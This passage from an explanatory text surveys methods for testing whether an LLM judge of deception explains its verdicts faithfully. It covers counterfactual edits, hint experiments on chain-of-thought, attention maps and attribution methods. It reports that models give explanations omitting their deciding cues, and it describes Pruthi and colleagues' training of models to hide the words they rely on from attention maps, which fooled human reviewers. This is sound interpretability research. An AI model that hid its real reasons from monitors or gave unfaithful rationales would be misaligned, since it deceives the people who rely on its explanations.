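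With only four cues, the correlation is fragile. If the judge cited hesitation 80% of the time, the correlation would rise to 0.75. Ranking the cues instead of using their exact effects gives 0.40, and squaring the effects, which is roughly what the Kullback–Leibler divergence does, gives −0.25. A researcher should therefore publish the table along with the correlation.

The correlation also fails to detect some failures. If the judge cited every cue half as often, the correlation would still be −0.04, although the judge would be leaving out twice as much. Nor does it measure whether the judge gets the direction of a cue's effect right. A judge might say that hesitation made a witness seem sincere when it had made a verdict of "deceptive" more likely. Both this correlation and the measure from Matton and colleagues would count that as citing the right cue. Direction matters for deception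 because judges have cited both too much and too little emotion as suspicious, and detail can count for or against a speaker.

Averages can also make a faithful judge look unfaithful. Suppose hesitation raises the log-odds by 8 in a fifth of the statements and has no effect in the rest. A judge that cites hesitation in exactly that fifth is faithful, but its 20% citation rate can look too low for an average effect of 1.6. To see that the judge is faithful, the researcher has to match each citation to the effect in the same statement.

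### When most edits change nothing

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, insert a random adjective or adverb into a text and check, for each insertion, whether the model's answer changes and whether its new explanation contains the inserted word. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B had to say whether a text implied that an older man was outdoors. The text described him sweeping the ground and another person entering a building. The model was 99.8% sure that the text left the question open. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it became 93.8% sure that the man was outdoors, but its explanation did not mention "greyish".

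An earlier measure, the Counterfactual Test, is the share of answer-changing words that the explanation mentions. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole text in every explanation. The Correlational Counterfactual Test prevents this by also including the words that had little effect:

CCT = correlation(mention, size of the change in probabilities)

Each edit scores 1 if the judge's stated reasons mention it and 0 if they don't. The size of the change in the verdict is measured by total variation distance, which for a judge with two verdicts is how far the probability of "deceptive" moved. A judge that repeats every statement in full mentions every edit, so its scores don't vary and can't correlate positively with the size of the change.

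Siegel and colleagues propose a simpler version, phi-CCT, that records only whether the answer changed. It works with services that don't provide probabilities, and it accounted for 92% of the variation in the original test's scores. Like any test that records only labels, it misses cues that move the log-odds without changing the verdict.

Both correlations depend on how often edits change the answer. Let T be the share of answer-changing words that the explanation mentions, F the share of other words that it mentions, and k the number of answer-changing edits divided by the number of other edits. Then

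phi-CCT = √k × (T − F) / √((T·k + F) × ((1 − T)·k + 1 − F))

On one of the datasets, only 1.4% of the insertions changed Qwen's answer. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 edits to witness statements and 14 of them change the verdict. A terse judge mentions half of those 14 edits and 2% of the rest, while a thorough judge mentions all 14 and 20% of the rest. The correlation between an edit being mentioned and changing the verdict is 0.35 for the terse judge and 0.23 for the thorough one. If half the edits had changed the verdict and the judges had mentioned edits at the same rates, the correlations would be 0.55 and 0.82, reversing the ranking.

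To avoid this problem, Siegel and colleagues ask a model for explanations of five lengths and plot T against F for each. The area under the curve, which they call F-AUROC, doesn't depend on k. It is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about which words mattered and 1 if they identify those words perfectly. With a single explanation length, the area is (1 + T − F) / 2, which gives 0.74 for the terse judge and 0.90 for the thorough one.

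Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models, with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters, on three collections of common-sense questions and sentence comparisons. Larger and more accurate models were more faithful on every measure. This seems to conflict with the high scores that Matton and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, but those scores were uncertain, and the tasks differed. Siegel and colleagues point out that on common-sense questions, people would probably approve of a capable model's real reasons, so its explanations are unlikely to conceal them. They warn that their results may overestimate faithfulness on tasks where people would disapprove of the real reasons. Judging deception could be such a task, for example if a judge disbelieved people because of their poor grammar.

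### Asking the judge for an edit that would change its verdict

A judge can also suggest the edit. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to rewrite a text so that their answer would change to a given target. They then gave the same model the rewritten text as a new question, and counted the rewrite as *valid* if the model gave the target answer. The six datasets covered decisions about people, income predictions, sentiment, sentence comparisons and school mathematics.

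Most models could write a revised text, but its validity varied greatly by task and was below 10% for most models on the mathematics problems. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B had to change a problem about the weight of a care package so that the answer became 25. The correct answer to its version was 22, and the model answered 26. Such failures partly reflect poor arithmetic. A test on deception would isolate self-knowledge better, because the target is the judge's own verdict, whether or not the witness lied.

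The new question has to go into a fresh conversation. On the mathematics problems, the models answered a much larger share of the rewrites as intended when they could still see their first answer and the request for a rewrite. They may have inferred from the conversation which answer was expected.

After a judge calls a witness's statement deceptive, the researcher would ask it for the smallest change that would make the statement seem truthful. If the judge adds the time of a phone call and a fresh run still returns "deceptive", its account of what counted against her was wrong, or at least incomplete. If the fresh run returns "truthful", the added time may not be the reason, since the classifier that Pfründer and colleagues tested rated lies as more truthful after paraphrasing alone. The researcher would therefore also need to test a placebo rewrite that rewords the statement without adding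 the time.

### Does an unmentioned cue make an explanation unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to treating omissions as proof of unfaithfulness. A model's answer depends on far more simultaneous calculations than a few sentences can report, so an explanation may be incomplete but accurate in everything it includes.

They studied models that reason before answering multiple-choice questions. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and looked at the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. In their main experiments, with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the reasoning didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of these cases, so a test based only on mentions would classify that reasoning as unfaithful.

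Zaman and Srivastava then applied other tests to the same reasoning. In one, they replaced it with three dots, and the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. This shows that the reasoning influenced the answer, but not that it correctly described what influenced the answer. Siegel and colleagues call the first property causal faithfulness and the second explanatory faithfulness, and a witness who wants to know why a judge disbelieved her needs explanatory faithfulness.

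Another argument uses repeated sampling. If the models left the hint out only for brevity, more attempts should eventually produce an explanation that mentions it. From n samples that switched to the hinted answer, c of which mention the hint, the researchers estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this came close to 0.9 with 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and for two less conspicuous kinds of hint, more attempts made little difference.

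This score can be high even when individual explanations rarely mention the deciding cue. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, about 90% of sets of 16 explanations would contain at least one mention. But a person accused of lying normally receives only one explanation, which would omit the deciding cue 87% of the time.

The program that detected mentions was also poor. It agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If these figures come from one sample, it reported a mention in about 11% of the explanations that had none. If its errors were also independent, it would report at least one false mention about 83% of the time when given 16 explanations that had none. The flat results for the other hints suggest a lower error rate there, but the detector's errors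 could account for part of the rise for the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests on the reasoning itself using only explanations that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

Their strongest evidence comes from *causal mediation analysis*, which separates the effect a hint has through the written reasoning from the effect it has directly. For a judge of deception and a hesitant witness, the two parts would be:

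- direct effect = change in the probability of "deceptive" when the statement becomes hesitant but the reasoning stays the one written for the fluent version
- indirect effect = change in that probability when the statement stays fluent but the reasoning comes from the hesitant version

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets, even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The hint therefore influenced the models' answers partly through their reasoning.

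But reasoning can pass on a cue's influence and still be misleading. A witness's hesitation might lead a judge to write that she was vague, and that sentence might then lead it to write "deceptive". The explanation isn't simply false, because the stated vagueness did contribute to the verdict, but the witness wouldn't learn from it that speaking fluently would have changed the outcome. The argument also applies only to judges that write their reasoning before their verdict. In both studies by Marioriyad and colleagues, the judge gave its choice before its reasons, so the reasons could not have passed on the labels' influence to the choice.

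Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a cue doesn't make the stated reasons false. To test whether they are false, a researcher has to edit the cues they cite. In the four-cue example, 80% of the judge's reasons omit hesitation, which makes many of them incomplete. 60% cite implausibility, although making a story more plausible lowers the log-odds by only 0.1 on average. Unless that average hides a few large effects, most of the reasons that cite implausibility are false on that point.

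## What do attention weights show about a verdict?

An attention map highlights the words that a language model weighted most heavily while producing its output. These weights are part of the model's actual computation, unlike a judge's written explanation of its verdict, but they don't reliably show which words changed the verdict. The map for a judge of deception might highlight "um" even if hesitation had no effect on the verdict, and a word that did affect it might have almost no weight.

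### From scores to weights

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token and updates all the vectors in a series of layers. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. From each token's current vector, the model computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first one receives:

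attention output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax converts one token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight = e^score / (sum of e^score over all available tokens)

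In a generative model, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The *verdict position* is the last token before the judge's label, and its final vector determines the log-odds.

The table shows an invented example with four tokens. In a real model, each token's value is a long vector, but here it is a single number. Positive numbers push the verdict towards "deceptive".

| Token | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
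|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker at the start of the text | 4 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "um" | 2 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| "home" | 1 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| "noise" | 1 | 0.04 | −3 | −0.12 |

The weight of 0.11 means 11% of this weighted average comes from the value at "um". It doesn't show the direction or size of the effect. "Noise" has less than half the weight of "um" but more than twice the effect, in the opposite direction.

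The attention weight on "um" may not reflect the word itself, because after the first layer the vector at "um" also contains information from earlier words. The vectors of later words also contain information about "um", so the verdict position can get information about the hesitation from the next word without giving any weight to "um".

### Combining heads and layers

Each layer has several *heads*, which compute attention in parallel with different queries, keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a single verdict comes with 1,024 weights for "um". A researcher who looks through them all will probably find a head that gives a high weight to whatever cue she has in mind.

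Averaging the heads prevents this kind of selection but can hide the few heads that matter. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), which concerns factual errors rather than deception, found heads that gave more weight to the preceding token when a model's answer was correct. Averaging all the heads in a layer largely hid this pattern.

Layers need a different treatment, because information passes through them in sequence. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed *attention rollout*, which traces the weights back to the original words. The model adds each attention output to the token's existing vector, so rollout assumes that half of a token's new vector comes from attention and half from its old vector:

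A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

W is the matrix of a layer's attention weights, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which represents each token keeping its own vector. Multiplying the A matrices of successive layers adds up the contributions of all routes from each word to the verdict position.

Suppose that in layer 1, "noise" gives "um" a weight of 0.6, and the verdict position gives "um" 0.1. In layer 2, the verdict position gives "noise" 0.8, itself 0.2 and "um" nothing. Halving the weights and adding the identity matrix gives

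rollout for "um" = 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15

The first product measures the route through "noise", and the second measures what the verdict position received directly from "um" in layer 1 and retained in layer 2. A map of layer 2 alone would have shown zero for "um".

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small model trained to predict whether a sentence's verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On DistilBERT, a small model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, they compared attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector. The correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

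Rollout also leaves out much of the computation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how information spreads through attention, not of how the vectors change. *AtMan* (2023) points out that rollout ignores the model's output probabilities, so it would give the same map for a judge's "deceptive" verdict as for "truthful". In *ContextCite* (2024), on all three generative models tested, rollout predicted the effect of removing parts of a text less accurately than a method based on repeated removals.

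### Large weights on uninformative tokens

The start marker in the example has a weight of 0.81 but almost no effect. Real models have the same pattern, known as an *attention sink*. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that in 4,096-token texts, the first token often received more than half of the last token's attention in all but the two lowest layers.

The softmax partly explains this. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when no word is relevant to it, so the weight has to go somewhere it does little harm. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens, so a large weight on it adds little to the head's output. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful because they stop the model from mixing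 the tokens' information too much. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) describes recent work arguing that sinks contain information about the whole text.

Leaving the first token out of the map and rescaling the other weights may not remove every attention sink, because *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found sinks at later tokens too, mostly in the middle layers. A highlighted comma in a witness statement may therefore be a sink rather than a cue.

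Sinks can also distort averages. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention declines with distance. In a LLaMA model with about 1 billion parameters, attention to a token 95 places back was 87% lower than to one five places back. At 100 places back, it was 3.7 times as high as at five, because some of the measurements at that distance were of attention to the first token.

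### The dispute over attention as explanation

The main dispute over attention weights began with older models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and combine the results in a single attention layer. They first removed one word at a time and checked whether removing the words with the largest weights changed the output most. The average rank correlation between a word's weight and the change in output was between 0.29 and 0.44 on six of seven classification datasets, and about 0.1 on the seventh.

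Jain and Wallace then kept the trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output probabilities by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but the search found weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same verdict. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible, so neither set of weights explains the verdict. Changing the weights did change the output in some cases, such as when the network identified a patient as diabetic, apparently from a few telling words.

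In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argued that Jain and Wallace's evidence was insufficient. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights separately for each text, and there may be no single network that would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a verdict can have more than one explanation, so finding a second doesn't disprove the first.

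To test this, they retrained whole networks to match the original outputs while using different attention weights. This worked, but the weights couldn't differ as much as in the earlier search. On film reviews, one retrained network was as accurate as the original, though its weights differed by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. On two news datasets, giving every word the same weight hardly lowered accuracy, so those datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains anything.

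In another test, they gave the weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the retrained network's weights. The original weights were also more useful than the retrained ones on two of the other three datasets, so they had captured which words are informative about the label. For a judge of deception, this would be evidence about cue validity, not cue use.

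Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on the kind of explanation one wants, plausible or faithful. They add that their retrained networks should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. Deception verdicts need faithful explanations, so the original objection to treating attention weights as explanations still matters.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide the words they used. They added a penalty to the training objective:

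total loss = usual loss − λ ln(1 − attention on the forbidden words)

The penalty grows as the forbidden words receive more attention, and λ sets its strength. The table shows the results for BERT, a language model from 2018, with attention averaged over heads.

| Task | Forbidden words | Attention on them, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Accuracy with the words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
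| Surgeon or physician | Gender words | 13.9%, under 0.001% | 97.2%, 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | Gender words | 80.8%, under 0.001% | 100%, 99.9% | 72.8% |
| Sentiment of a review followed by an unrelated sentence | The whole review | 59.0%, under 0.001% | 90.8%, 90.6% | 50.4% |

The sentiment task gives the clearest result. Without the review, the model could do no better than chance, so the retrained model must have used the review despite giving it almost no attention.

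Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which simpler models kept using forbidden words while giving them little attention. Recurrent networks copied information from the forbidden words to their neighbours before the attention layer. In a network without recurrent connections, the vectors of the forbidden words grew larger, which offset their small attention weights.

They also gave three graduate students biographies highlighted with the attention maps of recurrent networks that relied on gender to tell surgeons from physicians. With the original maps, the students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated maps, they thought it had influenced none. This shows that a judge could disbelieve people for their hesitations even though its attention map never highlights a hesitation. It doesn't prove that ordinary maps are misleading, because ordinary training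 doesn't include the penalty used to manipulate these maps.

### Cues read from the attention of deception classifiers

*Language of Persuasion and Misrepresentation in Business Communication* (2025) uses a recurrent network with an attention layer to detect deceptive business language. According to the paper, the layer highlights the parts of a text that help predict deception, such as expressions of uncertainty and excessive positive emotion. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in this kind of network agree only weakly with the effect of removing words.

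*A Domain-Independent Holistic Approach to Deception Detection* (2021) maps the attention of a BERT classifier for one deceptive message about opening a bank account. In the last layer's average, the words have nearly equal weights, and only a marker that separates pieces of text stands out, much like a sink. But one head highlights "you" and "bank", while others highlight "have", "account", "open", "need" and the exclamation mark. Depending on which head is chosen, this single example could support several different explanations of why the message seemed deceptive.

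In *LoRA-like Calibration for Multimodal Deception Detection using ATSFace Data* (2023), a video classifier gave the most attention weight to frames of a woman shaking her head and compressing her lips in a 34-second clip labelled deceptive. The paper takes this as a sign that the model treats these expressions as cues to deception, but the frames might differ from the rest in lighting or in the angle of her head. Masking the frames, or running the model on video of a truthful person making the same movements, would test that interpretation. Two versions of the visual classifier, trained with different kinds of attention layer, were equally accurate (73.12%), so a simple first check would be whether both give the most weight to the same frames.

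### Attention in generative models

*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024), one later answer to Jain and Wallace, removes the part of the weights that can't affect the output and calls what remains *efficient attention*. Suppose two words have identical value vectors and weights of 0.6 and 0.1. Swapping the weights doesn't change the output, and both versions become 0.35 and 0.35 after the correction. This makes the weights unique only among those that produce exactly the same vectors. But Jain and Wallace accepted any weights that gave nearly the same final prediction, even if the vectors before it were different.

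Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested attention on generative models that answered questions and summarised articles. They found that averaging over all heads was a poor guide to which parts of a text influenced Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. They therefore gave each head its own coefficient:

score of a word = sum over heads of (coefficient of the head × its attention to the word)

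They learned the coefficients by repeatedly masking random parts of the text and measuring how the probability of the model's response changed. This took 32 maskings for each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new text then required no more masking. The scores predicted the effect of masking about as well as methods that run many maskings on every text. This held for Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model.

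Attention in generative models therefore contains information about influence, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed masking experiments to extract it. The coefficients they learned for attention heads also carried over from a general dataset to particular tasks. They may not carry over to deception verdicts, because a head that helps copy a number into an answer may be irrelevant to a judgment of honesty. A researcher could learn new coefficients from a judge's log-odds and test them on held-out statements.

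Dangal and Shakya changed attention directly by adding up to 2 to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four small models. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24% in the cases they checked. The change had no measurable effect on two of the models, seemed to harm a third and had mixed effects on the fourth. They conclude that these tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, not through how much attention they receive. The evidence is limited because the largest model had 3 billion parameters and they ran each LLaMA model with two random seeds. The change may also have been too weak. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the weight by about 7.4 before rescaling, so a rise of only 16–24% is surprisingly small.

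### Masking words and disabling heads

The most direct test of an attention map is to block the connections it highlights and measure the verdict again. This requires a model whose internals the researcher can change. An *attention knockout* blocks connections by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used this method to find out where models retrieve facts. Blocking the last position's connections to the subject of a sentence, a few layers at a time, showed in which layers information moved from the subject to the last position.

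Blocking only the verdict position's attention to a cue can miss the cue's effect, because other tokens may already have picked it up. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, blocking the answer position from attending to the question lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532, since other tokens could still pass on information from the question. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that masking a trigger phrase only in the late layers had no effect, because by then the model had already copied the information elsewhere.

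Any knockout may also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the cue. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers for comparison. For the burglary witness who was both hesitant and vague, the results might look like this:

| Connections blocked in all layers | Log-odds of "deceptive" |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
| From the verdict position to "um" and "uh" | 1.2 |
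| From every later token to "um" and "uh" | 0.3 |
| From every later token to two harmless words | 1.3 |

In these invented results, the hesitation sounds affect the verdict, but mostly through other tokens. Blocking the sounds completely lowers the log-odds by 1.0 compared with the control. The rewrite that removed the hesitation lowers the log-odds by 1.2, perhaps because it also removed the repeated "I".

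The researcher can also disable whole heads by setting their output to zero. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) did this to Llama-3.1-8B when it had instructions to lie, and found that only a few of its 1,024 heads mattered much for lying. *The Point of No Return* (2026) instead replaced the output of selected heads with output from honest runs. In one 7-billion-parameter model, this made sentences that committed the model to deception 57.6% less likely, compared with 10.4% for random heads and 12.4% for other heads in the same layers. But shuffling the honest runs still gave a 32.5% reduction, so a good part of the effect didn't depend on using the right run. Both studies concern models that lie, not models that judge others.

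To test whether a judge's attention to "um" affects its verdict, a researcher would find the heads that give the word the most weight in one set of statements. She would then disable those heads while the judge reads a second set, with and without the hesitations. If the heads carry the cue, disabling them should shrink the difference in the verdict's log-odds between the two versions, while disabling random heads from the same layers should not. If the log-odds fall equally for both versions, the heads affect the verdict in general but don't explain why the judge disbelieves people who hesitate.

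## How do feature attribution methods score the words of a statement?

A *feature attribution* method scores each word of a statement for its contribution to the verdict. A positive score means the word pushed the judge towards "deceptive", and a negative score towards "truthful". Attention weights don't show this direction. Like counterfactual editing, most attribution methods change the text and run the judge again. But a program makes the changes, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a cue first, so she may find cues she would never have thought to edit.

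The four main methods are leave-one-out, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients. They can give the same word different scores for the same verdict because they compare the statement with different baselines and divide the joint effects of several words differently.

The statement from the burglary witness who was both hesitant and vague illustrates the difference. The judge's log-odds of "deceptive" were 1.4 for the full statement, 0.2 without the hesitation, −0.6 without the vagueness and −1.0 without either, so the two cues together raised the log-odds by 2.4.

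### Leave-one-out

The simplest method deletes one word at a time:

score = log-odds of the full statement − log-odds without the word

The baseline is the rest of the statement, without either cue. If the researcher treats each cue as a single word, hesitation scores 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 and vagueness scores 1.4 − (−0.6) = 2.0. These add up to 3.2, which is 0.8 more than the cues' combined effect. The extra 0.8 is the interaction between the cues, which both scores include because removing either cue removes it.

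Words that duplicate each other cause the opposite error. Suppose the witness says "um" three times, and a single "um" would have raised the log-odds just as much. Deleting any one of them leaves the log-odds unchanged, so all three score zero.

The sign of a score depends on which output the researcher measures. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), an early paper on the method, measured how well a model predicted the right answer without each word. In the film review "a bravura exercise in emptiness", the word "bravura" scored −0.85 because the model did better without it. *AISA* (2026), a system that classifies safety reports from highway construction, measures the probability of the model's top label. Measured in probabilities, the witness's hesitation scores 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 and her vagueness 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. The log-odds of "deceptive" suit a judge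 of deception better, because a positive score then always means that the cue made a verdict of "deceptive" more likely.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deletes many random sets of words and fits a simple formula to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for any classifier whose outputs a researcher can collect. The formula is a weighted sum:

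predicted log-odds = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing, and each w is that word's score. LIME chooses the scores that minimise

sum over versions of (similarity to the original) × (actual log-odds − predicted log-odds)²

The similarity is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the version and the original and σ sets how quickly the similarity falls as D grows. LIME usually keeps only a fixed number of words so people can read the result.

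For the witness, suppose that a version's weight falls to a third with each cue removed. The four versions then have weights of 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/9, and the best fit is

predicted log-odds = −1.45 + 1.0 × hesitation + 1.8 × vagueness

This formula predicts 1.35 for her full statement instead of 1.4, because a weighted sum can't represent the interaction. The scores also depend on the weights. They would be 0.8 and 1.6 if all four versions had equal weight, and would approach the leave-one-out scores of 1.2 and 2.0 if versions far from the original had almost no weight. A researcher who reports LIME scores should therefore also report σ and how well the formula fits.

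Another difficulty is that LIME deletes words at random, so a second run on the same statement can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this randomness as one of several sources of uncertainty in fitting the formula. Repeating the procedure shows how much the scores vary.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Applied to a statement, it adds the words one at a time, records how much each changes the log-odds, and averages over every possible order:

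score of word i = sum over sets S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of words in the statement, S is any set of words other than word i, |S| is its size, and f is the judge's log-odds when only the words in brackets are present. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

The witness's two cues can come in only two orders, so each has a weight of one half:

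hesitation = ½ × [−0.6 − (−1.0)] + ½ × [1.4 − 0.2] = ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 1.2 = 0.8

vagueness = ½ × [0.2 − (−1.0)] + ½ × [1.4 − (−0.6)] = ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 2.0 = 1.6

These scores add up to 2.4 because each cue gets half of the interaction. That split is a convention, and the scores don't show what would have happened if the witness had spoken fluently. The leave-one-out score shows that her log-odds would have fallen by 1.2, to 0.2, so the judge would still have called her deceptive.

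*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a version called SHAP. It proves that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the model's output, absent features must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The paper also shows that LIME's usual weights break at least one of these conditions, and derives weights that make LIME's regression compute Shapley values. The prediction of 1.35 for the witness is an example of such a violation.

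SHAP's baseline is the model's average output when none of the features are given. In practice, a program replaces the missing features with material from other texts. If the other witnesses' statements get average log-odds of −2.0, the scores have to add up to 1.4 − (−2.0) = 3.4, not 2.4. The same statement therefore gets different scores depending on which witnesses the researcher compares it with.

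LIME and SHAP also break up fluent sentences by deleting random words. A judge might treat the broken sentences as hesitation, and some of the change in the log-odds would then come from the broken grammar rather than from the loss of those particular words.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids deleting words. It gradually scales the numbers in each token's embedding up from a baseline to their actual values. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of each number as

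score = (x − x′) × average of ∂F/∂x along the straight line from x′ to x

F is the judge's output, x is the number's actual value, x′ is its baseline value, and ∂F/∂x is the gradient of the output with respect to that number. A word's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding.

The average is necessary because the gradient at the statement alone can mislead. If hesitation has already raised the judge's deception score as far as it can, slightly more or less hesitation doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero. Averaging along the line includes the points where changing the amount of hesitation still changes the score.

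Suppose that hesitation h and vagueness v could vary smoothly between 0 and 1, with log-odds

F = −1.0 + 0.4h + 1.2v + 0.8hv

which gives the right value for all four versions. The gradient for hesitation is 0.4 + 0.8v. It is 1.2 at the full statement, the same as the leave-one-out score, but it averages 0.8 along the line. The average for vagueness is 1.6. Integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore agree here.

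Feature attribution methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. A judge might work this way if the weaker of two cues limited its suspicion. Integrated gradients gives the whole effect to the weaker cue, because only that cue limits the output, while Shapley values give each cue half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. Mathematical proofs don't settle the choice, because each method is unique only under its own conditions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four new sets of conditions that single out integrated gradients.

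The usual baseline for text is an embedding of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's prediction is neutral, which for a judge of deception would mean log-odds near zero. But a judge with a strong truth bias might give a blank statement log-odds of −3. The scores for the witness's statement would then add up to 4.4 and partly explain why the judge departed from its usual answer.

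### Costs on a long transcript

The table compares the four methods on the two cues and gives the cost of scoring every word in a 2,000-word interview.

| Method | Hesitation | Vagueness | Sum | Cost for 2,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2,001 runs |
| LIME, with the weights above | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | As many runs as the researcher chooses, often 5,000 |
| Shapley values | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2²⁰⁰⁰ runs for exact values, or about 2,000 for each order sampled |
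| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute even for the witness's 20-word statement, which has about a million possible sets of words. Programs therefore estimate them from a sample of the orders in which words can be added. Leave-one-out also takes a lot of computation, because each run processes almost the entire interview, and the judge processes about four million words in total. Scoring whole sentences or answers instead of words reduces the computation for all the deletion methods.

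Integrated gradients doesn't need more steps for a text with more words, though each step takes longer. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps bring the result within 5% of the exact value. A researcher can check this for her own judge by adding up the scores and comparing the total with F(x) − F(x′). But the method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which commercial services don't provide.

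The choice of method can change which feature looks most important. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on models that predict loan defaults. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but the rank correlation among those eight was only 0.43, and the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh under SHAP.

### From words to cues

A witness can't learn why the judge disbelieved her from a list of 2,000 word scores, so the researcher has to group the words into cues. The researcher can add up the scores of all the words in a category, such as filler sounds or first-person pronouns, or delete the whole category at once and treat it as a single feature, as in the calculations above.

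These approaches can give different answers. Suppose "um" or "uh" alone has the full effect of hesitation on the witness's verdict. Leave-one-out then gives each sound zero, for a total of zero, but deleting both lowers the log-odds by 1.2. Shapley values also change when "um", "uh" and vagueness are three separate features. Each sound gets 0.33 and vagueness gets 1.73, so hesitation's total drops from 0.80 to 0.67 even though the judge and the statement are the same.

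Deleting the whole category is therefore better when the researcher has a particular cue in mind. Adding up word scores is more useful for exploring, provided she treats the totals as approximate. Word lists also overlap. The word "we" can count both as a pronoun and as a sign of belonging to a group, so its score is included in both totals.

### Vagueness, contradiction and missing detail

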